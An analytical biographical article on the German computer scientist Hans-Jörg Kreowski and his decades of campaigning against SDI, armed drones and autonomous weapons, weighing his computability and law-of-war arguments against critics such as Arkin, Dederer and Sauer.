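# Hans-Jörg Kreowski's campaigning against autonomous weapons and military AI

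## Who Kreowski is and why a theoretical computer scientist writes about war

Hans-Jörg Kreowski is a retired professor of theoretical computer science at the University of Bremen who has campaigned against the military use of computing since the early 1980s. He opposes weapons that choose their own targets, and he wants universities to do only civilian research and states to stop arming themselves for attacks over the internet. He writes his political articles mostly in German, and many of them appear in FIfF-Kommunikation, the journal of the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF), an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility.

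Born in 1949, Kreowski studied mathematics at the Technische Universität Berlin and took his doctorate there in 1978 under Hartmut Ehrig, a pioneer of graph grammars. Much of his research since then concerns graph transformation, which describes a computation as a series of steps that each replace one pattern in a network of points and lines with another. This research has no obvious connection with war. In a dinner speech for Kreowski's sixtieth birthday, Frieder Nake, a colleague in Bremen, said that everything he had found about Kreowski on the internet fell into two categories, theoretical computer science and opposition to war (Nake 2009, in *Für eine bessere Welt*).

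Kreowski's research overlaps with his campaigning. The University of Bremen's *Publications by Hans-Jörg Kreowski* shows that Aaron Lye, who co-wrote many of his recent papers on graph transformation, also co-wrote several of his articles on military AI. It also lists many papers on "autonomous units" and swarms, which Kreowski and his colleagues applied to logistics, including routing driverless vehicles without central control. He objects to autonomous machines and swarms when they carry weapons. He knows the civilian mathematics from his own work, but this doesn't make him an authority on weapons, as he has said himself.

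He has supported FIfF since its first days. He sat on its board from 1993 to 1997 and chaired it from 2003 to 2009. Hügel recalls in *Ein FIfFiger Informatiker* that Kreowski took over as chair in a critical phase for the association. An author's note in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026) still lists him as a board member. He also represents FIfF on the board of *Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("Science and Peace"), a quarterly that several professional peace groups publish together.

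### FIfF and the missile dispute

In 1983 millions of people in West Germany were protesting against NATO's decision to station nuclear-armed medium-range missiles and cruise missiles in the country. They signed petitions, marched, joined blockades and formed human chains. That same year, US President Ronald Reagan announced the plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a space-based missile defence better known as "Star Wars". By then, doctors, teachers, psychologists and natural scientists had each set up peace groups.

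Computer scientists had a particular reason to join in, because the new missiles and the proposed defence both depended on computers. Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V.*, traces FIfF to a 1983 initiative called "Computer scientists warn of the programmed nuclear war" and to local groups, one of them in Kreowski's own faculty. The founders met in Bonn on 2 June 1984. They modelled FIfF on an American association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and two of its representatives attended the meeting, including Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and well-known critic of his field.

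Writing about the founding in FIfF's first newsletter, Kreowski explained that the forum's purpose was to investigate, criticise and publicise the use of computing in armament and in preparing and waging war, and to point out alternatives. In time it should also take on the computer's role in destroying jobs and as an instrument of state control. The Frankfurter Rundschau, in a report that FIfF-Kommunikation (2024) quoted for the fortieth anniversary, also mentioned automation at work alongside military research. The association has stayed small, with about 700 members according to FIfF's *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*.

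Such a group means something more demanding by "responsibility" than a private good conscience. Streibl quotes a 1992 essay by Ute Bernhardt, Helga Genrich and Ingo Ruhmann, from a volume that Kreowski edited. In their view, computer scientists bear responsibility in any case, and the only open question is how. The three ask the profession to examine the aims and interests behind its own work, to help develop an adequate theory of computing, and to answer to society in open debate. On this view, a researcher can't hand over a working system and leave its use to others. The passage doesn't settle which projects a researcher should refuse, a question on which Kreowski had been blunter in his early talks.

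### "Together into the abyss"

In July 1984, weeks after the founding, Kreowski spoke at a "peace university" in Bremen. FIfF-Kommunikation reprinted the talk as Kreowski's *Neue Militärtechnik* (2012); the full title means "New military technology – still more war". He introduces himself as an "interested layman" in military matters with professional reasons for speaking. He says computing has become "purveyor to the court" for ideas of destruction, displacing even physics from first place. He also holds the other sciences responsible, and he thinks that preventing a nuclear holocaust is too narrow a goal on its own.

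His list of weapons then in development or planning already includes autonomous ones, which he has written about since. One is an "ultrasmart" anti-tank weapon made of several parts, each meant to find and destroy tanks by itself in flight. Another is an autonomous vehicle, from a 1983 plan by the US defence department's research agency, that would cross enemy territory alone, look for worthwhile targets and destroy them. He also mentions proposals for early-warning systems that would launch the counterstrike as well as report the attack.

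He counters all of these by pointing to the unreliability of computers. Operators and programmers make mistakes, components break, chips have manufacturing defects, and sometimes the requirements are wrong, so a system that meets them still does the wrong thing. He says that no scientific method can guarantee in general that a program is free of errors, and that one can even prove that no general solution exists.

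That last point is a standard result of theoretical computer science. It rules out a procedure that could tell for every possible program whether it does what it should. Particular programs can still be proved correct, so the theorem alone is not enough to condemn any weapon. Wrong requirements are the more serious problem, because a proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may leave out a case that later occurs.

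Kreowski's *Informatik und Militär* (2011), subtitled "Together into the abyss", reprints a lecture from FIfF's 1986 conference in Berlin. It begins with its epilogue, an invented story about a war that starts with a computer error. One day between 1995 and 2005, a German broadcaster interrupts its programme to report that the on-board computers of seven American battle stations in space have registered a threat from an unidentified attacker, and that the battle-management systems have already started countermeasures. Ten minutes later, the US president has approved nuclear warheads, and three missiles are on their way to targets around Moscow. The Soviet Union fires back from submarines before the two sides discover the error and use the hotline to stop the fighting.

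The White House explains three days later. Technicians had been testing the electrical systems of the battle stations and had switched off part of the power supply by radio. Because of a design and programming error, the computers mistook this for an attack. The government already thought a Soviet attack likely after recent tension in the Middle East. Nobody found the error in time, and the president struck to avoid losing the ability to defend the country. The death toll is 114 on the Soviet side and, so far, 317 on the American side, where the missiles missed their industrial targets by hundreds of miles. A commission then produces a thousand-page study that blames a long chain of unlucky circumstances and recommends conferences on how to rule out *human* error in future.

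Kreowski makes much of his argument through the joke at the end of the story. He says people tolerate failures in technology they have already accepted, such as cars and trains, but advocates of a technology that politics could still avoid always blame its failures on a person. He had two examples from that year, the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor. The fictional commission treats the disaster as a one-off and leaves the system itself alone. Readers who reply that engineers would find and fix this particular bug do the same, and so miss his point.

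In the story, a human being makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this is no safeguard. The president has only minutes to decide, and the machine's report fits the political expectation. Stefan Hügel, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation in 2026, recalls a real case that ended differently. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov prudently judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false, and so averted a nuclear war. Together, the two cases suggest that a human decision protects people only if the person has grounds to doubt the machine and the nerve to act on that doubt. The lecture itself proves nothing about SDI, because the system was never built and its software was never used.

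Kreowski's technical case against SDI concerns its software. The planners spoke of ten million lines of code. In an emergency, the software would have to register thousands of launches, track a far larger number of warheads, tell them from decoys and give the orders to destroy them. This required solving several unsolved algorithmic problems, at a level of reliability that computer scientists of the time thought impossible.

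His second reason, which has nothing to do with bugs, is that computing makes killing in war easier. In the 1984 talk he had already said that the "intelligent" weapons would probably not work as intended, but that this was no comfort, because 600 million dollars of development money would produce devastating killing machines in any case. He worried that generals and politicians might believe such weapons bring superiority and that wars are winnable again. Better software would address only his objection about bugs, and might even strengthen the second one.

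In the lecture, Kreowski also blames people well beyond those on military contracts. He coins the word "civilitary" (*zivilitärisch*) for a field in which civilian and military work are no longer clearly separate. Military projects such as the programming language Ada become general-purpose tools, and armed forces copy or buy the results of civilian projects. Researchers describe work on robotics, image processing or reliability in harmless words while the military waits to be the first customer. He includes concurrency and modularity, topics close to his own theoretical work. He supports this sweeping claim with examples and references, but does not measure how much research ends up in weapons.

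He concludes that nobody can justify computing for war and that the link between the two has to end. He thinks the most effective way to end it would be to remove the economic and social conditions that make wars possible. Until then, he asks his colleagues to work out the "utopia of a disarmed computer science", whose results are no longer fit for war. He doesn't say what that science would look like, and given how much he counts as usable for war, it's hard to see what would be left in it. His later campaigns for civil clauses at universities and for cyberpeace on the internet are more practical attempts at the same thing.

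### AI without the weapons

Kreowski does not oppose artificial intelligence as a whole. In *A World Worth Living*, Kreowski (2022) asks whether AI can help towards a peaceful world without poverty, hunger, exploitation or the destruction of nature, with equal rights and chances for everyone. He answers that it depends. AI is already useful in medicine, production and transport, he writes, but it also makes rich people richer, feeds surveillance and adds to the horror of war. He thinks it can help if all efforts go towards the goal, which would take a dramatic change in politics and the economy. He borrows his rule for both rulers and engineers from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who asked people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

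The paper and its longer German version, Kreowski's *Eine lebenswerte Welt* (2022), are hard on the profession. He calls the attitude of many AI experts arrogant and ignorant, because they build whatever someone pays for and disregard the limits of their methods. Some of his technical judgements are now outdated. He saw no serious sign that machines with general human-like intelligence would arrive soon or at all, and he expected technology to develop slowly and fall well short of its promises. AI has moved much faster since then. His moral conclusion still holds, because the question of what a technology is for becomes more pressing as the technology becomes more capable, but his remarks on what AI can't do are best read as a view from early 2022.

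He has pursued the constructive side mostly with Wolfgang Hofkirchner, a Viennese scholar of technology and society. In 2021 the two chaired a workshop on "digital humanism", a movement that wants people to shape technology according to human values and needs rather than be shaped by it. They have since written several pieces together, including a 2025 essay arguing that AI alone will not save mankind. Kreowski shares the movement's aims but doesn't much like its name, and in his own essay he avoids it where he can because he thinks humanism can't be digital.

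At FIfF's conference in Vienna in November 2025, Kreowski and Hofkirchner each explained how the idea relates to peace, and FIfF-Kommunikation printed their statements separately. Kreowski suggested reading cyberpeace as a plea for peace in the whole digitalised world, which would give it much in common with digital humanism. Hofkirchner started from the survival of humanity and concluded that technology for peace should be the first priority in design.

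### Drones, autonomous weapons and the law of war

Kreowski's later writing constantly refers to armed drones and autonomous weapons, which newspapers often confuse. An armed drone is an uncrewed vehicle that carries weapons, but a person may still fly it remotely, watch its camera feed and give the order to fire. An autonomous weapon, which Kreowski often calls a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once somebody has activated it. An armed drone becomes an autonomous weapon when its software takes over the choice of target. The anti-tank weapon from the 1984 talk would also have been an autonomous weapon, years before armed drones became familiar from the news.

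Kreowski describes autonomous systems in general terms that fit a warehouse vehicle as well as a weapon. Such a system observes its surroundings through several sensors, merges and evaluates the data, and then decides what to do next to reach its assigned goals. Several such systems that communicate with each other form a swarm.

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, binds all sides in a conflict no matter who started it. Fighters must distinguish military targets from civilians and direct attacks only at military targets. They may attack a military target even if civilians will probably die, unless the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They may not attack people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

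Kreowski opposes war itself, not only war crimes, so he would object even to an army that kept all of these rules. The rules matter to his claim that machines cannot act ethically, because applying them takes judgement. They contain no formula for "excessive", and somebody has to recognise a surrender in the confusion of a battle.

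## The argument that machines cannot be made fit to decide on killing

Kreowski's technical case against autonomous weapons responds to people who think engineers can program a machine to follow the law of war. He names Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, as his opponent. Kreowski (2011) answers Arkin in *Gehören Killerroboter vor ein Kriegsgericht?*, where he asks whether killer robots belong before a court-martial. He developed the argument further in a Berlin talk in December 2015, published as an essay in 2018, and in another Berlin lecture in December 2018. He is the sole author of all three texts.

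Arkin argued in a 2009 book that ethical machines are both possible and desirable, because a robot doesn't panic and can judge an order and refuse it without worrying about how its superiors will react. Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment for the German parliament, records that some supporters of such weapons add that machines never act out of anger or revenge, which could reduce war crimes. This case is strongest as a comparison with human soldiers, who kill civilians when they are frightened, exhausted or vengeful. A machine only has to do better than the soldiers it replaces, so showing that it will make mistakes is not enough to answer Arkin.

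Kreowski asks whether anyone may leave decisions about life and death to machines, and whether machines can act ethically in the sense of knowing the law of war, telling fighters from bystanders and sparing cultural sites. He answers with "a clear and unrestricted NO", which he wants to justify by the limits of computing. He therefore has to show that machines can never do these things, which is much harder than showing that they can't do them yet.

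### A borrowed word

Kreowski objects first to the word "autonomous". For Kant, autonomy is people's ability to determine themselves as free and rational beings and to act on principles they could want as a general law. Engineers use it to describe machines that people have designed and programmed. Kreowski (2018) writes about this from experience in *Autonomie in technischen Systemen*, because his own "autonomous units" for logistics came out of a Bremen research project (2004–2011).

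Each unit in his model has rules for changing its surroundings and a condition that regulates when it applies them. It is autonomous in the sense that it can apply any rule that fits the situation without direct interference from other units. It doesn't need freedom, reason or awareness to do this. Other units can influence it only by changing the surroundings so that a rule no longer fits. For example, a truck might collect a parcel unless another truck has already taken it.

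Kreowski finds the borrowed word "autonomy" understandable but calls it misleading when people ignore or hide the difference. Kreowski (2018) added in the lecture *Wie autonom sind sogenannte autonome Waffensysteme* that he thinks they often do so on purpose. He is right about the word, but this does little to show that machines are unfit to decide on killing. A machine can keep to a rule without understanding it, as a lift keeps to its weight limit, so a weapon without Kantian autonomy might still keep to the law of war. The political scientist Frank Sauer, in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, treats the dispute over definitions as secondary. He thinks the useful question is whether a person or a machine selects and attacks the target, and when and where.

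### What programs can compute

The next part of the argument comes from Kreowski's own field. A problem is computable if some program gives the right answer for every possible input after a finite number of steps. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Turing's thesis is that this machine can compute anything that any program on any computer can compute. The thesis lets mathematicians reason about all computers at once, and they have proved that some problems are not computable, among them the general check for programming errors that Kreowski had brought up in 1984.

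Kreowski applies this to "ethical behaviour" in machines. It might not be computable, and he says that wouldn't astonish him. A program for it might exist in principle without anybody knowing how to write it, and perhaps nobody would ever prove that it works correctly. The program might also be impossible to understand, need too much time or memory, or be unreliable.

Every item on this list is something that could go wrong, so the list shows only that failure is possible. It would also fit the software of an airliner or an intensive care unit. Kreowski nevertheless concludes that such weapons cannot respect the law of war. The same gap between possibility and certainty appears in the lecture, where he declares on one slide that ethics is not computable and says on a later one that this only seems probable to him.

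Another difficulty, which he doesn't discuss, is that only problems with infinitely many possible inputs can be uncomputable. A weapon with a given set of digital sensors and a limited mission can receive only a finite, though enormous, number of inputs. In principle, a table could list the right response to each. So Turing's results can't rule out a lawful weapon, and the actual obstacle is that nobody knows how to fill in the table.

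Kreowski sees this problem too, and writes that even for the part of ethics that may be computable, there is no model precise enough to program from. In the lecture he points out that engineers always need a model to test or verify a system against. This is his best technical point, and it returns to his earlier worry about wrong requirements in missile defence. Engineers can check a weapon against a specification, but nobody has written a specification for deciding as a conscientious soldier would.

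### Killing "heuristically"

Even a computable problem may take too long to solve. Kreowski notes that almost all planning and optimisation problems, including route planning, target search and scheduling, are NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast exact method for one would give a fast method for them all. Nobody has found such a method, and the known exact methods need time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

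A delivery route illustrates this, though the example isn't Kreowski's. A van with 20 stops can visit them in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer checking a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to try them all, and one more stop would make it take 21 times as long. A method from the 1960s avoids checking every order by storing the best way through each subset of the stops. It needs only about 400 million steps, which takes less than half a second at a billion steps a second. That method also slows down exponentially as stops are added, but modern solvers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of places because they can discard huge groups of orders at once.

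Kreowski lists the ways engineers cope with hard problems. They hope that the worst case is rare, break off a long calculation and try something else, or use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that run fast but usually miss the exact solution, mostly by an unknown amount. He considers none of these methods acceptable where no mistake is tolerable. In the lecture, he concludes that autonomous weapons will probably kill "heuristically" and "approximately".

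The phrase is memorable, but it conflates two kinds of mistake. In optimisation, a route that is two per cent too long counts as a wrong answer, but it harms nobody. Telling whether a man beside a truck is a fighter or a farmer is a different problem. It is hard because evidence is missing, and no amount of computing time would supply it. Soldiers also decide by rules of thumb. Kreowski's point does hold when a weapon has to choose among many targets in seconds and nobody can tell how far its choice is from the best one.

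### Law in ordinary language

Kreowski's argument from the law of war, which doesn't depend on any theorem, is that the rules exist only in natural language, have no unambiguous interpretation and aren't precise instructions for action. He calls it "hopeless" to turn them into a program that does what it should. In the essay he adds that even lawyers disagree about individual provisions, so weapons makers can hardly build in the correct answer.

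An air strike in Afghanistan shows how much the law would require of a machine. On 4 September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered the bombing of two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had hijacked and that were stuck on a sandbank. The two bombs killed between just over ten and just over a hundred people. In *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)*, Hans-Georg Dederer works out what an autonomous aircraft in Klein's place would have had to decide. It would have had to judge whether the people helping to free the tankers or drawing off fuel were taking part in hostilities or were protected civilians. It would also have had to judge whether the likely harm, for instance to a farmstead 250 metres away, was out of all proportion to the advantage of destroying fuel that the Taliban could use in attacks, and whether it should warn people by flying low or leave the job to ground troops. To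 do this, it would have needed background knowledge of the conflict and would have had to follow a changing scene for several hours at night.

Dederer, a law professor in Passau, thinks it reasonable to doubt that a weapon could ever make such assessments and give reasons for them. He describes applying law as going back and forth between a general rule and a particular situation, and usually learning something in the process. But he doesn't conclude that AI can't apply law. An international tribunal has judged proportionality by what a "reasonable well-informed person" would have concluded, and Dederer sees no reason in principle why people couldn't program a machine to meet that standard. Until then, he would allow limited weapons where the hard judgements don't arise, for example where there are only military targets, as long as a commander keeps the weapons there.

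Dederer has the stronger argument on the question of principle. Soldiers work with the same ambiguous rules, so ambiguity alone can't disqualify a machine. Language models now also handle legal texts that nobody has first translated into formal rules, so Kreowski's premise that a program needs unambiguous instructions no longer holds. But checking the machine is still difficult, because where lawyers disagree about the right answer, no test can establish that the machine usually finds it.

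Dederer also corrects those who argue as Arkin does. He writes that a weapon doesn't have to be better than a "normal" combatant, but by this he means the soldier the law expects, not the average soldier in real wars. A machine that commits fewer crimes than real soldiers might therefore still break the law. The comparison with real soldiers still matters morally, because anyone who prefers the soldiers would have to explain why more civilian deaths are acceptable. In the three texts, Kreowski insists on the flaws of programs but never compares them with the flaws of people. He does suggest that promises of this kind bring in a lot of research money, which may well be true, but that doesn't show the promises are false.

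### Self-driving cars as a test

Kreowski had the same doubts about self-driving cars, where they are easier to check. In the essay he asked whether the cars could know the traffic code and apply it correctly, and whether the code was computable at all. He also asked whether they could read dirty, hidden or bent signs, and how they would react where human drivers act on intuition and anticipate what others will do. He thought these questions were largely open and the technology was still at an early experimental stage.

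The American company Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. It reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In 2025, however, some of its cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children, which led Waymo to issue a software recall that December.

The traffic code is also written in ordinary language and leaves room for interpretation, and driving involves hard planning problems too. If ambiguity and NP-hardness made safe conduct impossible, Waymo couldn't have the safety record it does. The school bus incidents are still the kind of failure Kreowski had in mind, since a human driver immediately understands that children may be about to cross the road.

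Success on the road doesn't carry over to weapons. Waymo can count its crashes over millions of similar miles, but after an air strike it's often unclear who was killed. Other drivers seldom try to fool a self-driving car, while an enemy has every reason to fool a weapon. In 2022, Sauer warned that opponents might cheaply trick very expensive AI weapons, and he mentioned cars that ran stop signs after someone had put a little reflective tape on the signs. His key example of machines failing in new and complex situations was the disappointment with self-driving cars, but that example is now much weaker. A weapon can hold its fire when its software has low confidence, just as a car can pull over, but an army that wants speed will be tempted to set the confidence threshold low.

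Kreowski's general view of AI has held up less well. In 2011 he described its achievements as "extremely narrowly limited phenomena", technical imitations of single feats, and remarked that a machine that barks is still no dog. Today a single model can write software, interpret photographs and prove new theorems. He also wrote in the essay that people can't rebuild what they don't understand. Engineers have since built systems with abilities that nobody can explain in detail, by training them on enough data. This is a concern for weapons, because it is hard to vouch for a system that nobody understands.

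### Who decides, and who answers for it

Kreowski calls the question in his title rhetorical. He argues that killer robots don't belong in the dock, because the commanders who deploy them commit the crimes. He writes that the developers and programmers can't expect an acquittal either, "because they will know what they are doing". His reason, given in the essay, is that people program the "autonomous" killing and so decide about life and death during development, not on the battlefield. In the lecture he adds that making the decision earlier makes it much harder to control.

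This fits badly with his complaint, in the same texts, that people are leaving the decision to machines, because if the programmers have already decided, the machine merely carries out their decision. The two claims are consistent only if "decide" means something different in each. The developers settle a general policy, but nobody decides about the particular person the weapon kills. This objection is more precise than "machines decide", and better software wouldn't remove it, because the developers would still be settling the fate of people they never see in situations they can only guess at.

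His confidence that developers "will know" is harder to defend. He says the programs may be impossible to understand, and developers of trained systems choose the data and the training method but don't write the rule by which the weapon picks a target. They could know that the weapon will probably kill unlawfully without knowing whom or when. That would be recklessness, which is serious but different from planning a murder, yet Kreowski calls developers and commanders "potential murderers".

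Kreowski states who he thinks should answer for killings by autonomous weapons, but courts couldn't always convict those people under present law. According to Dederer, if a weapon has passed the required legal review and the commander has used it as instructed, everyone involved may have acted lawfully, even if the weapon then kills civilians it should have spared. He proposes making states liable for the harm regardless of fault, perhaps with an exception for those that can show they took due care.

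### The demand for a ban

Kreowski compares autonomous weapons to landmines, which can't tell a soldier from a civilian either, and wants states to ban them as they have banned biological and chemical weapons. In the lecture he calls it "abysmal and perverse" to equip machines with procedures for deciding on life and death, because they neither work flawlessly nor meet ethical requirements. His condemnation would weaken if machines became able to do both. Sauer's moral objection applies however accurate the algorithms are. He argues that a society that hands killing over to algorithms treats people as objects, including enemy soldiers. Dederer disagrees, because the law of war already lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers purely for being enemy soldiers.

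Kreowski's arguments do support the more modest demand that nobody send a weapon into a crowded town until someone can show that its attacks there would be lawful. States already have to review the legality of new weapons. But this demand wouldn't justify banning every weapon that selects its own targets. Kreowski and Lye mention in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs* that the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have long had modes in which they detect and attack incoming threats without human consent. A ship that shoots down a missile on the high seas raises few of the questions that the tankers raised in Klein's case.

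In 2018 Kreowski criticised his own government because Germany was not among the 26 countries that, by his count, supported a ban in the UN talks. He found this odd, since the government kept stressing that the German armed forces would not use autonomous weapons. Sauer describes German policy more favourably. He writes that Germany had worked with France for years towards international prohibitions and obligations, but lacked an official strategy of its own. He wants Germany to make effective human control compulsory and to give up weapons aimed solely at people.

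To show that the doubts are widespread, Kreowski cites an open letter from AI and robotics researchers that appeared at a conference in July 2015 and called for a ban. By the end of 2017 it had more than 20,000 signatures, over 3,500 of them from specialists. In the lecture he also mentions a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and signed by 242 organisations and 3,170 individuals. The number of experts who signed makes it hard to dismiss the worry as uninformed, but it doesn't prove that the machines can't work.

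By 2023 he had little hope of a treaty. He and Aaron Lye wrote that no ban was in sight because Russia, the United States and many other states rejected one. They describe full autonomy as a software update that may already be installed but unused in various uncrewed systems. They give no evidence that it is, but if they're right that an update is enough, inspectors would find a ban very hard to enforce.

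Kreowski nevertheless continued to sign appeals, including the Potsdam Call of August 2025. CircleID's *Learning from History* (2025) lists him among the 34 academics from 21 countries who signed it, alongside the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. FIfF-Kommunikation's *KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden* (2025) reprinted the German version. The signatories ask world leaders to keep decisions over life and death in human hands and to negotiate as the Cold War powers did over nuclear arms. They accept that autonomous weapons allow targeted strikes, but see the danger in the loss of human control and a lower threshold for violence. The text does not mention computability, so someone who rejected most of Kreowski's technical argument could also have signed it.

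The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a joint appeal by its president and the UN secretary-general in August 2026. The two leaders urged states to adopt new rules quickly and warned that the world was close to letting machines target people autonomously. But Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) pointed out that they didn't call for a blanket ban.

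At the UN talks in Geneva, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks ended on 21 November 2026 with governments pledging to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years. This went further than Kreowski and Lye had reason to expect in 2023, but the governments left open whether the new rules will be legally binding, and a ban is still not in sight.

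## Armed drones, AI targeting and the arms race

Kreowski wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but most of his writing about actual wars concerns weapons where a person still decides whether to attack, at least formally. He thinks this human involvement makes much less difference than governments claim.

### Killing by remote control

In *Gegen bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr*, an appeal from autumn 2020, Kreowski begins with the American record. He writes that the United States has used armed drones thousands of times, often to carry out death sentences without trial and in breach of the law of war. He adds that it has killed people on the basis of outward characteristics and that many thousands of civilians have died. Three years later, Kreowski and Lye described the American missions in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Iraq as contrary to the law of war, dropping the word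 "often", which had allowed that some strikes may have been lawful.

In a targeted killing, a state kills a particular person it selected beforehand. In a signature strike, the attackers don't know who the target is, but analysts infer from his movements and contacts that he is a fighter. According to FIfF's *Targeted Killing* (2024), President George W. Bush first approved signature strikes in 2008, for use in Pakistan.

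Whether such killings are lawful depends first on whether they happen in an armed conflict. *Wann hat der Staat das Recht zu töten?*, from the Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte, is organised around the same distinction. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without trial, so the lack of a trial does not by itself make a killing unlawful. Elsewhere, the state may kill only as a last resort to protect life. The United States claimed to be at war with al-Qaeda and its allies wherever they were, a claim many lawyers reject. Kreowski's objection is strongest for strikes far from any battlefield and for signature strikes, because the law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. His objection goes too far if it covers all such killings, since nobody disputes that there was a war in Afghanistan.

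His death toll of "many thousands" also looks too high. Humanistische Union's *Drohnen töten deutsche Staatsangehörige in Pakistan* (2013) gives 2,562 to 3,325 deaths for 2004 to 2012, including 474 to 881 civilians, 176 of them children. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which tracked American strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen until 2020, counted between 910 and 2,200 civilian deaths. Such counts may miss people.

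Germany is involved because of Ramstein, an American air base in the south-west of the country. Many drone pilots sit in the United States, and their signals travel by cable to Ramstein, which relays them by satellite. FIfF belongs to a campaign against the base. In a press release printed in FIfF-Kommunikation (2019), the association accused the government of ignoring "drone murders" and condemned the "double tap", in which the attackers wait after a strike and then kill the people who come to help. The release credits Edward Snowden with revealing that the US president approved targets every Tuesday, but the New York Times had reported the Tuesday meetings in 2012, a year before his leaks.

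Kreowski also took up the subject in the Grundrechte-Report, an annual review of civil rights in Germany. He co-edited the 2019 edition (Humanistische Union, *Grundrechte-Report 2019*, 2019) and contributed a chapter on extralegal killing. The next year's edition included Gössner's *Mitverantwortung der Bundesregierung für US-Drohnenkrieg* (2020), a chapter on the German government's share of responsibility for the US drone war.

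In March 2019, three Yemenis who had lost relatives in a 2012 drone strike won a case against Germany. A court in Münster ordered the government to check whether drone strikes conducted through the Ramstein air base broke international law, and to act if they did. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2019), pointed out that the court did not consider all such strikes unlawful. The plaintiffs lost on appeal in 2020. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany can owe protection to people abroad, but only if there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law, and it found too little evidence of such a danger.

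In *Ein kurzer Einblick in die Arbeit der Enquête-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kreowski (2019) summarises what he told a working group of the German parliament's commission on AI. He said that drones already flew and searched for targets by themselves, and that the information they produced was so suggestive that it left the pilot very little to decide. He therefore saw no great technical or ethical difference between autonomous and "almost autonomous" weapons, and wanted arms control to cover both.

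His evidence was the number of civilian deaths, which is weak because civilians also die when people pick targets without software. Drone crews at that time also did far more of the searching themselves than he suggested. FIfF's 2024 statement describes how American helicopters killed 23 Afghans after a drone crew in Nevada, overloaded with data, had overlooked children in the group. (The statement places this at a wedding in February 2011, but the victims were travelling in a convoy in February 2010.) People misread the pictures by themselves in this case, so it supports his view that human control can be hollow but doesn't show that software made it so.

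### Arming the Bundeswehr's drones

Germans have argued about whether to acquire armed drones since 2012, when defence minister Thomas de Maizière called for them (Bayer and Meißner 2020, *Bewaffnete Drohnen*). In 2018 the governing parties agreed to lease the Israeli Heron TP and to decide in a separate vote whether to arm it. According to Kreowski, the five drones cost over a billion euros, and arming them would cost at least another hundred million.

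Supporters of armed drones wanted above all to protect German soldiers abroad. Franke and Scheidt (2020) argue that fighter jets are seldom available at once and can't stay over a patrol or camp for as long as a drone can. They add that the objection about civilian deaths mainly concerns American strikes. In its report, the defence ministry (BMVg, 2020) promised that operators would generally work near the area of the mission and that an authorised superior would decide on each use of weapons, which could be called off at any time. In its *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung* for a parliamentary hearing, the Max-Planck-Institut für ausländisches öffentliches Recht und Völkerrecht confirmed that neither international nor constitutional law generally forbids armed drones.

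Kreowski mocks the argument by writing "protection of the soldiers in the field camps" three times in a row. He responds by asking how many attacks five drones could stop, what would happen if the enemy had air defences, whether armed drones would tempt governments into more and riskier missions, and whether Germany could protect its soldiers by not sending them abroad. The question about tempting governments is his best, but he gives no evidence that armed drones have this effect. He also wrongly claims that no German soldier had died in an enemy attack in the previous ten years. Several died in attacks in Afghanistan in 2011, and another died in a firefight there in May 2013.

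Schüller (2020) pointed out in *Werkzeuge für den Völkerrechtsbruch* that the government had promised to use the drones only lawfully, but held views on what is lawful that courts and many scholars reject. He argued that Germany should leave the drones unarmed until those views changed. The ministry's careful release procedure doesn't answer this objection, because a promise to obey the law gives little protection if the government interprets the law too generously.

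In the autumn of 2020 Kreowski expected the Social Democrats to give in and vote for the weapons. They refused that December, but after Russia invaded Ukraine the budget committee approved missiles for the Heron TP on 6 April 2022. Kreowski had also asked in 2020 how anybody would prevent the step from armed drones to autonomous ones, since those too might seem necessary to protect soldiers. In 2025 Germany ordered its first loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they have a target and then crash into it. It ordered them for trials from the start-ups Helsing and Stark. Helsing advertises that its HX-2 can search for and attack targets without a continuous data link, while a human can stay in control of the critical decisions. Whether a person is involved therefore depends mainly on the weapon's users.

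### From Strategic Computing to FCAS

In their 2023 article, Kreowski and Lye trace this development back to the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the US defence department started in 1983 in response to a Japanese programme for a new generation of computers. Its three military aims were a voice assistant for air force pilots, a battle-management system for the navy and self-driving land vehicles for the army. The vehicle Kreowski warned about in his 1984 talk came from this initiative.

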